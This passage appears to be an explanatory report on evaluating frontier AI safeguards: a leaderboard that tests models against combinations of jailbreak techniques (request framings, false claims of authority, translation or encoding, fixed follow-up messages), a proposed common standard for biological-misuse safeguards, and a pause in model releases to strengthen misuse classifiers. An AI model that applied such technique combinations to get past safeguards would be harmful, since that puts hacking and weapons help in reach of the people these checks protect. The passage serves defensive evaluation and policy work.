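The first version covers 67 known techniques and their combinations. The techniques are 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 transformations such as translation or encoding, and six fixed follow-up messages. No known or easily discovered combination should reliably get usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. By the leaderboard's 75% threshold, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short, while Claude Fable 5 and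 GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures.

For developers that fall short, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, adding independent filters for inputs and outputs, and training the model to prioritize its developer's instructions over a user's. They also advise testing combinations of attacks, because a defence that stops two techniques separately may fail when someone uses both.

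A model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure. The first version includes only static attacks, and developers could train their models to resist the published techniques without making them much safer against new ones. FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks private and plans to revise the list, which should help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the minimum when they buy AI services or use it to decide which models need closer testing. The minimum suits both purposes because a model that fails it has a weakness that competitors have shown how to fix.

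The Minimal Standard wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable 5, however. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, so its result describes the safeguards after the repair. FAR.AI's more technical set of test requests also left out those that someone could make innocent by rephrasing them. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes cases such as a request to fix faulty code.

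### A common standard for biology

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, addressed the wider problem in June 2026 in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The report makes seven recommendations under four principles:

- Companies should test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and for harmless requests that the safeguards block. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards.
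- They should judge each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
- They should specify how safeguards will become stronger as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
- They should give vetted scientists access to more capable versions, with extra oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions.

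Fable 5 shows why the second principle matters. It is the same model as Mythos 5, but a single safety verdict for both would be meaningless. The version Anthropic planned to give selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards, would also need its own assessment.

The recommendations concern biology, but similar rules for hacking would have helped in June, when, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials improvised. Anthropic would already have published how it reassesses its safeguards after a new finding and what share of harmless coding requests those safeguards block. The company and the government could then have argued about Amazon's report using an agreed procedure and the same figures.

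GovAI doesn't claim its work is complete. Most current evaluations test the model and its immediate safeguards, but not access controls or monitoring after release. GovAI outlines how evaluators might combine all of these into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a particular kind of attacker. A level that stops a novice might be far too low to stop a government laboratory. Someone would still have to decide which attackers a given model must withstand.

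### More time before release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the classifiers against misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until Anthropic improves them.

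In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This delay is separate from the pause in releases, for which he gave no end date, though some headlines merged the two. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that models already on the market remain available.

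Few other measures change the two sides' iteration budgets the way pausing a release does. Before release, the public can't try to jailbreak the new model, while the developer can test it as many times as its resources allow. If the developer finds a weakness, it can fix it before any outside attacker can use it.

Suppose one try in 100,000 would reveal a certain weakness, and the developer makes 2,000 independent tries a day. In 30 days, the developer makes 60,000 tries and has a 45% chance of finding the weakness. In 90 days, it makes 180,000 tries and the chance rises to 83%. If the public makes a million tries a day after release, somebody will probably find the weakness within hours.

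Waiting helps much less with very rare weaknesses. If only one try in ten million works, 90 days of testing has less than a 2% chance of finding the weakness, but the public would find it in about ten days on average. The developer therefore still needs monitoring and quick repairs after release. A pause can also give the developer time for work that more tries can't replace, such as designing a new kind of classifier, which Anthropic estimates takes weeks to months.

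The extra time helps only if the developer uses it. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had since moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Longer outside testing would help too. UK AISI had only a brief first look at Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and more time might have shown whether its partial jailbreak would become universal.

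Attackers also make progress while they wait, because they can practise on existing models whose classifiers may resemble the new ones and use stronger open-weight models to write their attacks. Competitors may release equally capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case an attacker has no reason to wait for Anthropic's. To deal with this, Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

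Anthropic hasn't published the standard its classifiers must meet before releases resume, so outsiders can't tell how close the classifiers are to meeting it or whether the company might lower it under commercial pressure. In the meantime, defenders also have to do without the new models unless they get early access. Anthropic gave some companies and government agencies early access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, which let them look for flaws in their own systems before the public had anything comparable. SecureBio says this gave defenders useful time, but notes that it depended on one company's choice.
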